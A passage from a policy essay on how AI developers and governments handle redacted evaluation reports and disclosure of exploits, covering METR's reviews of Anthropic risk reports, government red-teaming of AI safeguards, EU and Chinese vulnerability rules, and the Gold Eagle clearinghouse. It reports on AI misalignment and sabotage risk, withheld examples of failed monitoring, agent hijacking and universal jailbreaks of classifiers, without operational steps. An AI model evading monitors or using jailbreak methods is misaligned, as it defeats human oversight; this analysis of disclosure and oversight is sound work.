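- Interpretation: the overall conclusion, what would falsify it, predictions for the near future, the time staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

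Most of this is harmless to publish. Knowing that staff had four days to interpret the results tells an analyst a good deal and doesn't help an attacker. But a sample question about making a pathogen spread more easily, published with its correct answer, is itself hazardous, and a sufficiently detailed account of elicitation may serve as instructions for attackers. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave such details out of the public report, give them to an independent third party such as an AI safety institute, and print that party's statement in the report. They flag the entries most likely to need this treatment, but developers may also use it for other entries if they reasonably believe that disclosure would not be in the public interest.

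The standard also covers omissions unrelated to hazard. For its report on the o3 model, OpenAI turned a published multiple-choice biology test into an open-ended one. That made the test harder and more realistic, but outsiders can interpret the score only if they know exactly what changed. McCaslin and colleagues also cite the practice of reporting results only from models with safeguards switched on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it will be once someone finds a jailbreak. An agency can ask for all of these facts without receiving an attack method. If a developer says it can't disclose the number of runs because of the hazard, the agency should doubt the explanation.

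### How much a reviewer sees

A third party's statement is worth little if the third party had little access to what it was checking. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access for outside evaluators and matches them to terms in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | EU term | When it might suit |
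|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send queries and read the outputs | Minimal | "Best practice" | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Grey-box: a limited view of the model's internal workings | Substantial | "State of the art" | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: full access, including extra training | Comprehensive | "More innovative" | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

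"Information" here can include training data, the way the company deploys the model, its internal test results and its safeguards. Details of elicitation and records of what the model did are the most valuable to a reviewer of redactions. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators can interpret a company's results more accurately if they know how it tested the model, for instance whether it used versions with extra training. They add that a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, can help to distinguish a refusal from a real lack of ability. A reviewer would need such a record to interpret Tarn's score of zero out of ten with an ordinary prompt.

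The same access makes a leak worse. An evaluator who can retrain a model and probe its safety filters learns how to bypass them, and one who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how between them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with methods common in other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, logs of every file opened, and on-site reading rooms. Evaluators also have their own controls. For example, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, sorts what it knows into six confidentiality levels (METR 2026). At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they use codenames.

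Outside evaluators are often limited more by time than by access. Charnock and colleagues report that UK AISI and the research group Apollo each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish safety documents but lets them redact what they must to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The published version must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for redacting allows. The developer must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

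For an agency, the duty to keep the original is more useful than the duty to justify redactions. A justification can be a single vague line, since a full one might reveal what the developer removed. But a developer that must keep the original for five years takes a risk if it publishes a false summary, because a court or an auditor could later compare the two. The statute's weakness is that it appoints nobody to make the comparison while the finding still matters. New York's RAISE Act, whose text Delaney and colleagues call substantially identical, also allows necessary redactions.

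The EU's code of practice, which applies only to developers that sign it, gives a regulator a fuller report than the public sees. Signatories must describe to the European AI Office how they use the model, including in developing other models, and all their security measures. They can publish a summary instead, removing details to protect safeguards and commercial secrets. The AI Office has no spying or military duties, so it has no obvious use for an attack method.

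### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports are the best available test of redaction in practice, because METR has repeatedly read the unpublished versions and written about them. In its first review, METR (2025) received redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage human work, and obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. Anthropic supplied more material for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered the later Opus 4.6, including five passages missing from the public version, a draft of its internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

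In a later, wider report dated February 2026, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research posed very little risk of a catastrophe. METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate. Part of it came from a staff survey with few respondents and coarse questions, and Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". One answer matters in a small survey, and a reader who has only the summary can't find a mistake like that. METR still agreed with the conclusion, but because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

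The February report also shows how a developer can withhold evidence without redacting anything. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic relied on unpublished evidence but marked no specific redactions, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. California's duty to justify redactions may not apply here, since the developer removed nothing from the document.

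The misalignment section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight numbered claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version for METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

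So in at least one respect, the redactions made the company look safer than it was. That doesn't prove a bad motive. Examples of failed monitoring would help people evade it, which is a legitimate reason to withhold them. But an agency that read only the public report would have overestimated the monitoring and missed METR's reason for agreeing that the risk was low. If the risk is low because the models are not yet capable enough, that conclusion will no longer hold when the models improve.

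### The November assessment

METR's November work went much deeper, examining how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR interviewed employees and had about 11 weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it received: metrics on several stages of training, computing budgets, test scores for internal models, analyses of the speed-up, forecasts for a future model, and interviews. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models.

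In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. They thought that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. The report opens by explaining that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

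METR had better terms for its November review than for its October one. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing. In November, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether the findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic cut more from the November review, probably because METR had learned more that the company would not release. METR had spent 11 weeks with the company's data, whereas for the October review it had read one internal report.

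A companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), compares the August report with Anthropic's private version. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes a small but important difference between the two versions. The public report described the speed-up as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers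 better.

The public wording was consistent with the private estimate but still misled readers. Intelligence agencies require a tearline to agree with the original report, and Anthropic's sentence would probably have passed that test. Only someone with both versions could see that figures of 1.97 and 1.2 would have led to the same public sentence.

### Attackers and competitors

Anthropic said the November redactions were aimed at "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Withholding information from competitors raises different problems from withholding it to prevent misuse.

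A misuse redaction keeps an attack method from anyone who might use it, which may include a security agency with offensive duties. A competitor redaction keeps know-how from rival companies. An agency is not a rival, so the main reason to withhold competitor-redacted passages from it is the risk of a leak or theft. The agency therefore has a stronger claim to see these passages than those redacted to prevent misuse. A developer that prepares one redacted version for everybody makes the mistake of withholding training metrics that an official could safely read, along with exploit code that the official might be tempted to use.

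The two grounds can overlap. Orrin Labs' prompts and tools would help a criminal attack hospitals and a competitor build a better product. A training method that speeds up other developers is a trade secret, but anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast to control would also see it as a hazard. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, so the company can defend the November redactions on both grounds. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, which gave it an ordinary commercial reason. Brinsa reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the cuts made it harder for outsiders to verify METR's findings. He defended them on commercial grounds, since rivals could learn from the missing details how to speed up their own research.

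Developers could reduce the confusion by stating the reason for each removal, so that an agency would know which passages to ask for. A note such as "removed: training metrics, commercial" would be no burden. Orrin Labs would have to give both reasons for removing its elicitation paragraph, so the agency would know that it was asking for reusable material if it requested that paragraph.

### Whether a reviewer can vouch for the rest

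The obvious complaint about redacted reports is that the removed passages often contain the proof. This happened in November, when the main public evidence was an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. The index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A reader with only the public evidence could reasonably have believed in a speed-up of only 10%. METR settled on a figure of about two partly because of evidence it could not show.

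Defenders of redaction reply that a reviewer who has seen everything can tell readers whether the missing information matters. METR has a standard sentence for this. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it. A reader who trusts METR can then ignore the other redactions. When METR can't write that sentence, as in November, the reader at least learns that the redactions matter.

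The value of such assurance depends on what the reviewer has to vouch for. Suppose a reviewer examined the original of Orrin Labs' report and wrote: "We read the logs of all twenty attempts. In the seven successes, nobody intervened after the start. We ran the exploit on a fresh server and it worked. Two engineers spent three weeks on the tools described in the removed paragraphs. Nothing else that was removed would change these findings." For most purposes, this statement is as good as seeing the logs. Any competent person with the same access would have written much the same, so the reader only has to trust that the reviewer is honest and careful.

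In November, by contrast, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together. The team was not unanimous, and a second reviewer with the same access might have reached a different figure. Readers were therefore relying on METR's judgment, which METR thought they had to do "much more than would be ideal". *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes the same distinction. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, accepts that outside scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they should not have to trust them on hard scientific questions. She adds that if evaluators publish only a verdict, nobody can tell good evaluators from friendly ones.

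To vouch for a negative finding such as "we found no such ability", a reviewer has to judge whether the search was thorough, and they can't do that from logs alone.

Some critics would not trust METR to check Anthropic even if it had the facts. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it lacks independence, staff, and any authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The essay quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared building that hosts some of them. METR takes no payment for its reviews, though companies give it access to their models and free use of them. The objection about authority is the strongest, since Anthropic could decline individual requests for data and made the final decisions on redactions. METR's findings are some evidence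 against the objection about independence, since it found the miscounted survey answer, the weak monitoring and the 1.97, all of which embarrassed the company. But METR has accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion about catastrophic risk in each of its 2026 reviews of these reports, and outsiders can't fully check whether it should have.

### A reviewer for a security agency

McCaslin and colleagues suggest an AI safety institute as the third party. In Britain that would be UK AISI, which already works with part of GCHQ. Using a private reviewer such as METR would keep the unredacted report outside government. METR wrote its reviews for the public, so we can only infer whether such a reviewer could also serve an agency.

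The work itself would transfer well. An agency could ask the reviewer about details left out of a public report, such as whether a lone criminal could repeat Tarn's success or how much of the three weeks was spent on tools that are now easy to buy. The reviewer would answer from the original without handing it over. The reviewer could also check that the agency's version agrees with the full report, as cleared officials can with a tearline. This would give the agency some of the protection it lacks when a company sends it only a rating.

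The terms would have to change, because METR's right to disclose how far redactions affected its findings applies to what it publishes, and an agency would want the reviewer free to brief it on what the company has kept from the public. Some developers would then show the reviewer less. The reviewer's staff would also need security clearances, because an agency's questions can be secret. For example, asking whether Tarn could break into a particular foreign telephone system would reveal an interest in that system. The public would also want to know that it was getting the same conclusions as the agency, and the reviewer could not easily prove this, even if it promised so in print.

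Speed is also a problem. METR's 11 weeks are more than twice the 30 days of early access in Executive Order 14409, and its reviews of the August report came out in October and November. A reviewer already working inside the company could be quicker. Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. An agency that heard separately from two such reviewers could see where they disagreed, and so how much of each answer was judgment.

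There is little evidence so far on how well review works for the most dangerous material. METR's reviews of Anthropic dealt with misalignment and the pace of research, where most sensitive passages were sensitive for competitive reasons. None tested whether a reviewer can vouch for a finding whose proof is a working exploit or a correct answer about a pathogen. A reviewer could probably confirm that Tarn's exploit works, and an agency could use that confirmation to decide how worried to be.

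## Full technical detail released in stages or to chosen recipients

The programmers who have to repair Ledgerpost can do little with only a reviewer's assurance that Tarn's exploit works. They need the technical detail, so the remaining choices are who else receives it and when.

### Jobs that need the method

An engineer who receives a report of a flaw first tries to reproduce it by feeding the reported input to a fresh copy of the program and checking that the program fails as described. This shows which versions have the flaw and how serious it is. Even experts can misjudge a flaw's seriousness without testing it. In July 2025, CAISI worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on its user's behalf, and found two previously unknown flaws. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the testers first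 thought that the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. A report of that conclusion alone would have misled OpenAI. The testers then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the AI agent itself, and the attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, a sophisticated attacker could have controlled the computer that the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites.

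To write a fix, the engineer also has to know why the input works, because a patch that blocks only the demonstrated input may leave close variants working. The engineer then uses the exploit again to check that it fails against the repaired program.

Many users can't install a patch on the day it appears, so security firms write rules that detect an attack as it crosses a network. A firm needs a sample of the attack to check that its rule catches it, and plenty of ordinary traffic to check that the rule doesn't flag harmless messages. The firm can draft a rule from a written description but can't test it properly.

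AI safeguards need similar work. Developers often screen conversations with classifiers, models trained to spot forbidden requests and answers, and improve them by training and testing them on successful bypasses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, note that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks, but only if the developer has a few examples. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and UK AISI have advised that developers who invite public reports of bypasses should make those reports easy to track and reproduce, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

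### Government testers' reports in 2025

The ChatGPT Agent case is part of the best-documented exchange of such detail between AI developers and governments. On September 12, 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their voluntary work with CAISI and UK AISI. These findings went from the government testers to the companies, which is the opposite direction from Orrin Labs' report.

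Anthropic asked the testers to attack its Constitutional Classifiers, which spot and prevent jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers received early versions before release, along with models whose protections ranged from none to full. They could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger defences. Anthropic also gave them the safeguards' design and known weaknesses, its detailed policy on which requests to block, and live scores from the classifiers. With the scores, a tester could see immediately whether a small change had brought an attack closer to success.

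OpenAI gave UK AISI comparable access from May 2025 to test OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. UK AISI received prototypes, models with certain guardrails removed, internal policy guidance, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off some protections during testing, including the system that bans abusive accounts, so testers could examine one layer at a time.

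The testers reported their findings to the developers in meetings as well as documents. Anthropic and the testers were in touch daily during critical phases. OpenAI and UK AISI met about once a week. OpenAI worked through more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports from UK AISI and built new test configurations in response to its findings.

OpenAI took no more than one business day to fix the two flaws that CAISI found. Work on the safeguards lasted from May until August, with UK AISI repeatedly attacking them and OpenAI strengthening them. Some reports led to engineering changes, others to changes in policy enforcement or further classifier training. One universal jailbreak (a method that defeats safeguards across many kinds of harmful request) led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards against the whole class of attack instead of blocking the single example. Anthropic would have struggled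 to identify that class from a rating of "High" alone.

Both accounts come from companies that want credit for cooperating. OpenAI does acknowledge, however, that UK AISI used its inside access to find certain failures that would have been much harder for a malicious user to find. By the end, UK AISI judged that building a universal attack on the full system took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that a real attacker would probably have lost the account before finishing. An agency that received only the number of jailbreaks found would therefore overestimate the danger from ordinary criminals. The complete reports are also more dangerous than most outsiders' reports, because they combine a working attack with knowledge of the defences.

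The public received much less information, mostly after the repairs. Anthropic described each group of weaknesses in a few sentences, and OpenAI outlined what the attacks achieved without giving the steps. This is a simple form of staged release, in which the developer receives the method first and everyone else receives a general description later.

Neither company's account covers what the testers may keep afterwards or show to other agencies. CAISI and UK AISI invented the methods, so they had them in full from the start, and both work with national-security colleagues. A developer therefore can't decide how much of such a finding to give the government. The developer could only negotiate conditions on the finding's use before granting access.

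Outside researchers have a harder time reporting what they find. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers. They complain that OpenAI and Anthropic make researchers sign nondisclosure agreements before accepting reports of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear jailbreaks. Anthropic's terms bar participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks outside the programme without the company's consent. A researcher who gives a company the full method may therefore be unable to give a government even the conclusion. Other companies do less to handle such reports. When Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI in October 2025, the only response was automated.

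Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that nondisclosure agreements continue to cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Researchers could also tell governments and any other developer whose models have the same weakness. In the longer term, an independent clearinghouse would notify the affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Anthropic already has a channel closer to this proposal for reporting jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5's cyber safeguards. It set up the channel after the US government reportedly suspended access to that model within days of its launch. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without a nondisclosure agreement, and may report the same jailbreak to other companies.

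The proposal doesn't settle how much detail each government body should get. A developer needs the prompts to repair its classifiers, but an official who wants to know how many serious jailbreaks remain unfixed, and for how long, doesn't need them.

### The EU's reporting schedule

For ordinary software, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*, 2024) sets out what the authorities must receive and when. It covers hardware and software sold in the EU. Once a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must report the flaw through a single online platform to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), usually in the country where it has its main EU base. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, normally sees the report at the same time.

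The table shows the three stages, following the text of Article 14 in Prighter's *Reporting obligations of manufacturers*.

| Report | Deadline | Required content |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer learns of the exploited flaw | That attackers are exploiting a flaw, and the EU countries where the manufacturer knows the product is available |
| Vulnerability notification | 72 hours after the manufacturer learns of it | General information about the product; the general nature of the flaw and the exploit; what the manufacturer has done and what users can do; how sensitive the manufacturer considers the information |
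| Final report | 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available | A description of the flaw, its severity and its impact; any available information about the attackers; details of the remedy |

The early warning resembles an aggregate judgment, and the second report a redacted one. The fullest description is due only once users have some way to protect themselves, though many won't have installed the fix by then. The manufacturer doesn't have to hand over a working exploit at any stage. The authorities don't need one because their job is to warn people and coordinate the response, while the manufacturer makes the repair.

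Suppose criminals started using the Ledgerpost flaw in Europe. Within a day, Ledgerpost's maker would have to report the attacks and list the countries where it sold the program. By the third day it would have to add, for example, that the flaw lets outsiders take over a server without a password, and that users should disconnect the program from the internet until a patch is ready. The maker could keep the exact input that triggers the flaw among its engineers. It must separately tell affected users about the flaw and how to reduce the risk, so hospitals would not have to wait for the final report. If the maker is slow to tell them, a CSIRT may do so instead.

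Orrin Labs' discovery would not trigger this reporting deadline, because the duty applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw. Tests on a sealed network do not count. Companies may report other flaws voluntarily. The Act therefore suits a manufacturer that already has the technical detail. An AI developer that finds a flaw in someone else's program has to first give the manufacturer the full method.

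### Holding details back within Europe

The first CSIRT must pass each report promptly to its counterparts in the other countries where the product is available, under Article 16, reproduced in Prighter's *Establishment of a single reporting platform*. In exceptional circumstances it may delay all or part of a report. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) lays down when. The risks of passing the information on must outweigh the benefits, and limits on how recipients handle it must be inadequate to control those risks. At least one of these conditions must also hold:

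- The manufacturer expects to provide a remedy within 72 hours. If it misses that deadline, the CSIRT must send the report on.
- The information is sufficient to create an exploit, particularly if attackers with little skill could use the flaw.
- The CSIRT can share enough of the report for the others to protect their own countries, and withhold the rest until a remedy is available.
- The CSIRT is acting as a go-between in a private disclosure, and the parties have not yet consented to wider release.

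The second condition puts the idea of an attack method into law. In the European Commission's example, a flawed version of a program differs only slightly from earlier, safe versions, so a report that just identifies the flawed version could show an attacker where to look. The third condition tests a redaction by whether its readers can still do their jobs, which is a better test than whether the document looks harmless.

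A CSIRT may also withhold a report from one counterpart and send it to everyone else, if that team has had a security incident or there is good reason to think it can't keep secrets. The excluded team regains access when it shows that it has fixed the problem.

ENISA usually sees the full report, even when a CSIRT delays sharing it with other countries. In "particularly exceptional circumstances", the manufacturer can trigger a restriction on ENISA's access to the 72-hour notification by indicating that attackers have exploited the flaw in only one member state, that sharing would harm that state's essential interests, or that further circulation would itself create an imminent high risk. ENISA then learns only that a notification exists, what kind of product it concerns, the general nature of the exploit, and that someone has invoked security grounds.

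### The objection that governments would collect unpatched flaws

The European Commission's first draft would have required more detail at the start. Under its article on *Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2022), manufacturers would have had to send ENISA "details concerning that vulnerability" within 24 hours. In October 2023, more than 50 security experts warned EU policymakers in an open letter that this would give dozens of government agencies access to a constantly updated database of unrepaired flaws, which spies could use or thieves could steal. They also warned that researchers might become reluctant to report flaws to manufacturers if they knew governments would hear about them so soon.

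The experts asked for a ban on using the reports for intelligence, surveillance or offensive operations. They also wanted manufacturers to report only after a remedy was available, and then within 72 hours.

The final text partly addresses this objection. It keeps the 24-hour deadline but requires much less information at that stage, and reports go first to a national team that can delay passing them on. Where no remedy exists, the platform's operators must ensure that information is shared under strict security and only with people who need it. But the second report is due after 72 hours even if no patch exists, and neither Article 14 nor Article 16 contains the ban on intelligence or offensive use that the experts wanted. The Act therefore reduces what a government could misuse and how many people could steal it, but leaves misuse by a legitimate recipient to other laws.

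Concern about theft also continued after the redrafting. In June 2026, *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), a commentary from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, still called the resulting registry "an extraordinary target". The duty covers only exploited flaws, so at least one attacker already knows each of them. But a flaw known to one criminal group may be unknown to many others, and a thief could learn every flaw in the registry at once.

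The reporting platform opened on September 11, 2026, the day the reporting duty took effect, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026). ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* records an upgrade on October 20. The platform has been open for less than three months, so it is too early to judge whether the CSIRTs are making sensible use of their power to delay.

### Microsoft's early warnings to security firms

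A company can also voluntarily vary the detail by recipient. Through the Microsoft Active Protections Program, which began in 2008, Microsoft tells selected security firms about flaws before it releases patches. This gives the firms time to prepare detection rules before attackers study the patches to learn what they repair. Some members also received proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates the flaw and lets a firm test its rules. Members promise to keep the material secret. In 2012, after demonstration code leaked, Microsoft expelled a Chinese firm, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking that promise.

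In July 2025, attackers used flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing server, to break into hundreds of organizations, including the US agency that manages the nuclear stockpile. A researcher had demonstrated the original flaws at a hacking contest in May. Microsoft gave members of the programme advance notice in late June and early July and released its first patches on July 8. The earliest attack attempts it later identified were made on July 7. Microsoft attributed the attacks to groups based in China and investigated whether a member had leaked the details. The timing is suspicious, but the attackers might have found the flaws themselves, and Microsoft declined to discuss the status of its investigation.

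Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that Microsoft had nevertheless changed the programme. Firms in countries that require them to report flaws to their governments, including China, would no longer receive demonstration code. They would instead get "a more general written description" at the same time as the patches.

Microsoft based the restriction on the law in each firm's country, so it didn't have to prove that any firm had leaked. This makes sense, because even an honest firm can't keep a promise of secrecy if its government can override it. The drawback is that the firms' customers will get detection later, and their supplier will probably have tested it less well. Members in other countries also still receive the code and could leak it.

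### China's 48-hour rule

The Chinese rule took effect in September 2021. Companies that provide network products, including software, must report any flaw in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it. The report must identify the product, model and version and describe the flaw's technical characteristics, severity and reach. The rule also forbids giving unpublished details to foreign organizations other than the product's provider.

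The rule, unlike the European one, covers flaws that nobody has yet exploited, which are the most valuable to an intelligence service because no defender is looking for them. It also requires a flaw's technical characteristics within 48 hours, while the EU asks for its "general nature" within 72.

The ministry has shown that it expects prompt reports. In late 2021, a researcher at Alibaba Cloud privately told the Apache Software Foundation about a severe flaw in Log4j, a component of a vast number of programs. This was normal practice, because the foundation maintains Log4j and had to write the fix. The ministry then suspended a cooperation arrangement with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told it too.

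The rule provides for the ministry to share reports with a centre under the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, China's national incident response team. Using public records, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found in *Sleight of Hand* (Atlantic Council, 2023) that CNCERT/CC in turn shares flaws with partners that include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Other partners were a contractor that has worked with the Chinese military and a university centre with links to military hacking.

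This is good evidence that spies can obtain the reports, but weaker evidence that they use them. Microsoft wrote in 2022 that the rule probably explained an increase, during its first full year, in attacks by Chinese state groups using previously unknown flaws. That inference rests mainly on timing. Nobody has published a case that traces a flaw from a mandatory report to a state operation. Still, spies' access to the reports through official channels is enough reason for developers to be cautious about where a recipient may send an exploit.

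### Gold Eagle

The White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that Executive Order 14409 called for, in July 2026, after it had already begun taking in reports. CISA, the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of War help the Treasury run it. The private participants include open-source software groups and companies that operate critical infrastructure, but the White House did not name any. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said that developers of open-source AI models were involved but did not specify which, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), a Reuters story. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that an official told reporters the hunt for flaws would use closed models such as Anthropic's Mythos. This doesn't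 establish that Anthropic submits its own findings to Gold Eagle.

Participants submit software flaws, especially those found with AI, to the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, which validates them, removes duplicate reports, ranks the rest and coordinates patches. Gold Eagle works with VINCE, a platform that the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has long used for private disclosure. CERT/CC's ordinary form asks how an attacker would exploit a flaw and what the attacker would gain, so a useful submission comes close to full technical detail. Orrin Labs could report the flaw in Ledgerpost, but the clearinghouse has no evident use for the success rates or the three weeks of preparation.

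It is a little unclear even how reports enter the system. The university told Cybersecurity Dive that VINCE would take in AI-scale reporting and use automation to rank the reports for CERT/CC. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, instead describes VINCE as the platform through which Gold Eagle discloses flaws, and quotes CISA guidance that people should keep using VINCE for "traditional vulnerability disclosure".

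Critics told Cybersecurity Dive in August that the programme was run by the wrong agency, too small, or unnecessary. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, said that the private sector was doing the job well and that Congress had given the government's part of it to CISA. Katie Moussouris, who founded the security firm Luta Security, pointed out that researchers and software makers have trusted CERT/CC for decades and have working relationships with CISA, but have no such ties to the Treasury on this subject. She also thought CERT/CC had too few analysts for a programme of this size. Reports could wait weeks or months, and during that time each flaw would be on file but unrepaired.

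"Increased centralization of unpatched vulnerabilities is a juicy target", Moussouris said, since a hacker could get in one place what would otherwise require breaking into more than a thousand projects and companies. Thieves have taken attack tools from government agencies before. According to The Record, Gold Eagle was already taking in flaws when it launched, while its administrators were still building a system to distribute them without leaks.

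She still thought that a clearinghouse would have "real value if it is executed well", by confirming findings before they reached overworked maintainers and sending the fixes to everyone affected. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, doubted that anyone would report to Gold Eagle first, but thought it suitable for flaws that need national coordination. That would fit a staged release, in which the manufacturer gets the method immediately and the government learns of the flaw when hospitals and utilities have to act together.

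Companies may also hesitate for legal reasons. Shane Barney, a former federal security official, told GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that firms know little about how they would be protected, particularly if they report a flaw that has no fix. Their main protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which was due to expire on September 30, 2026. Wiley Rein's lawyers advised companies to look for safeguards in the contract terms if the law lapsed or its coverage was uncertain.

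The government has not made public what the NSA can see. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* lists the NSA's director among the officials who make up the clearinghouse under the executive order. The White House's launch statement doesn't mention the agency, but the NSA could still have access because it is part of the Department of War, which helps to run the programme. The NSA might read every submission on arrival, see only a ranked list, or learn of a flaw when the patch comes out. The difference matters to a company whose report includes a working exploit.

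The list of private participants isn't public. As of late July, the administration had issued no guidance on confidentiality rules for submissions or on how it would set priorities, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). CISA published a fact sheet in August, but Cybersecurity Dive still found that the government had said very little about how the clearinghouse would work.

It is also unclear whether a submitted flaw could end up in an offensive operation. EPIC's *Vulnerabilities Equities Process* describes the procedure the US government uses to decide whether to tell a manufacturer about a flaw or keep it for intelligence, law enforcement or attack. Officials have not said publicly whether flaws sent to Gold Eagle can enter that procedure. Orrin Labs could reduce the risk by sending the exploit to Ledgerpost's maker and giving Gold Eagle only the program's name, the flaw's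 severity and advice for hospitals. The clearinghouse could then help spread the warning, but it would have to ask the maker whether the flaw was real.

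## Proving a claim without revealing the method

If Orrin Labs could prove that its exploit works without handing the exploit over, Gold Eagle would not have to ask Ledgerpost's maker whether the flaw was real. Two cryptographic tools help. A hash commitment fixes the contents of a secret document, so that its owner can't change it later without being detected. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about a secret is true without revealing the secret. Anthropic uses hash commitments for software flaws that its models find. In March 2026, Google used a zero-knowledge proof to support its announcement that future quantum computers could break a common kind of encryption with fewer resources than experts had thought.

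### Committing to a document

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the file, or to find two files with the same string. To commit to a document *m*, Orrin Labs calculates its hash, *c* = H(*m*), and publishes *c*. When it releases *m* months later, anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with *c*.

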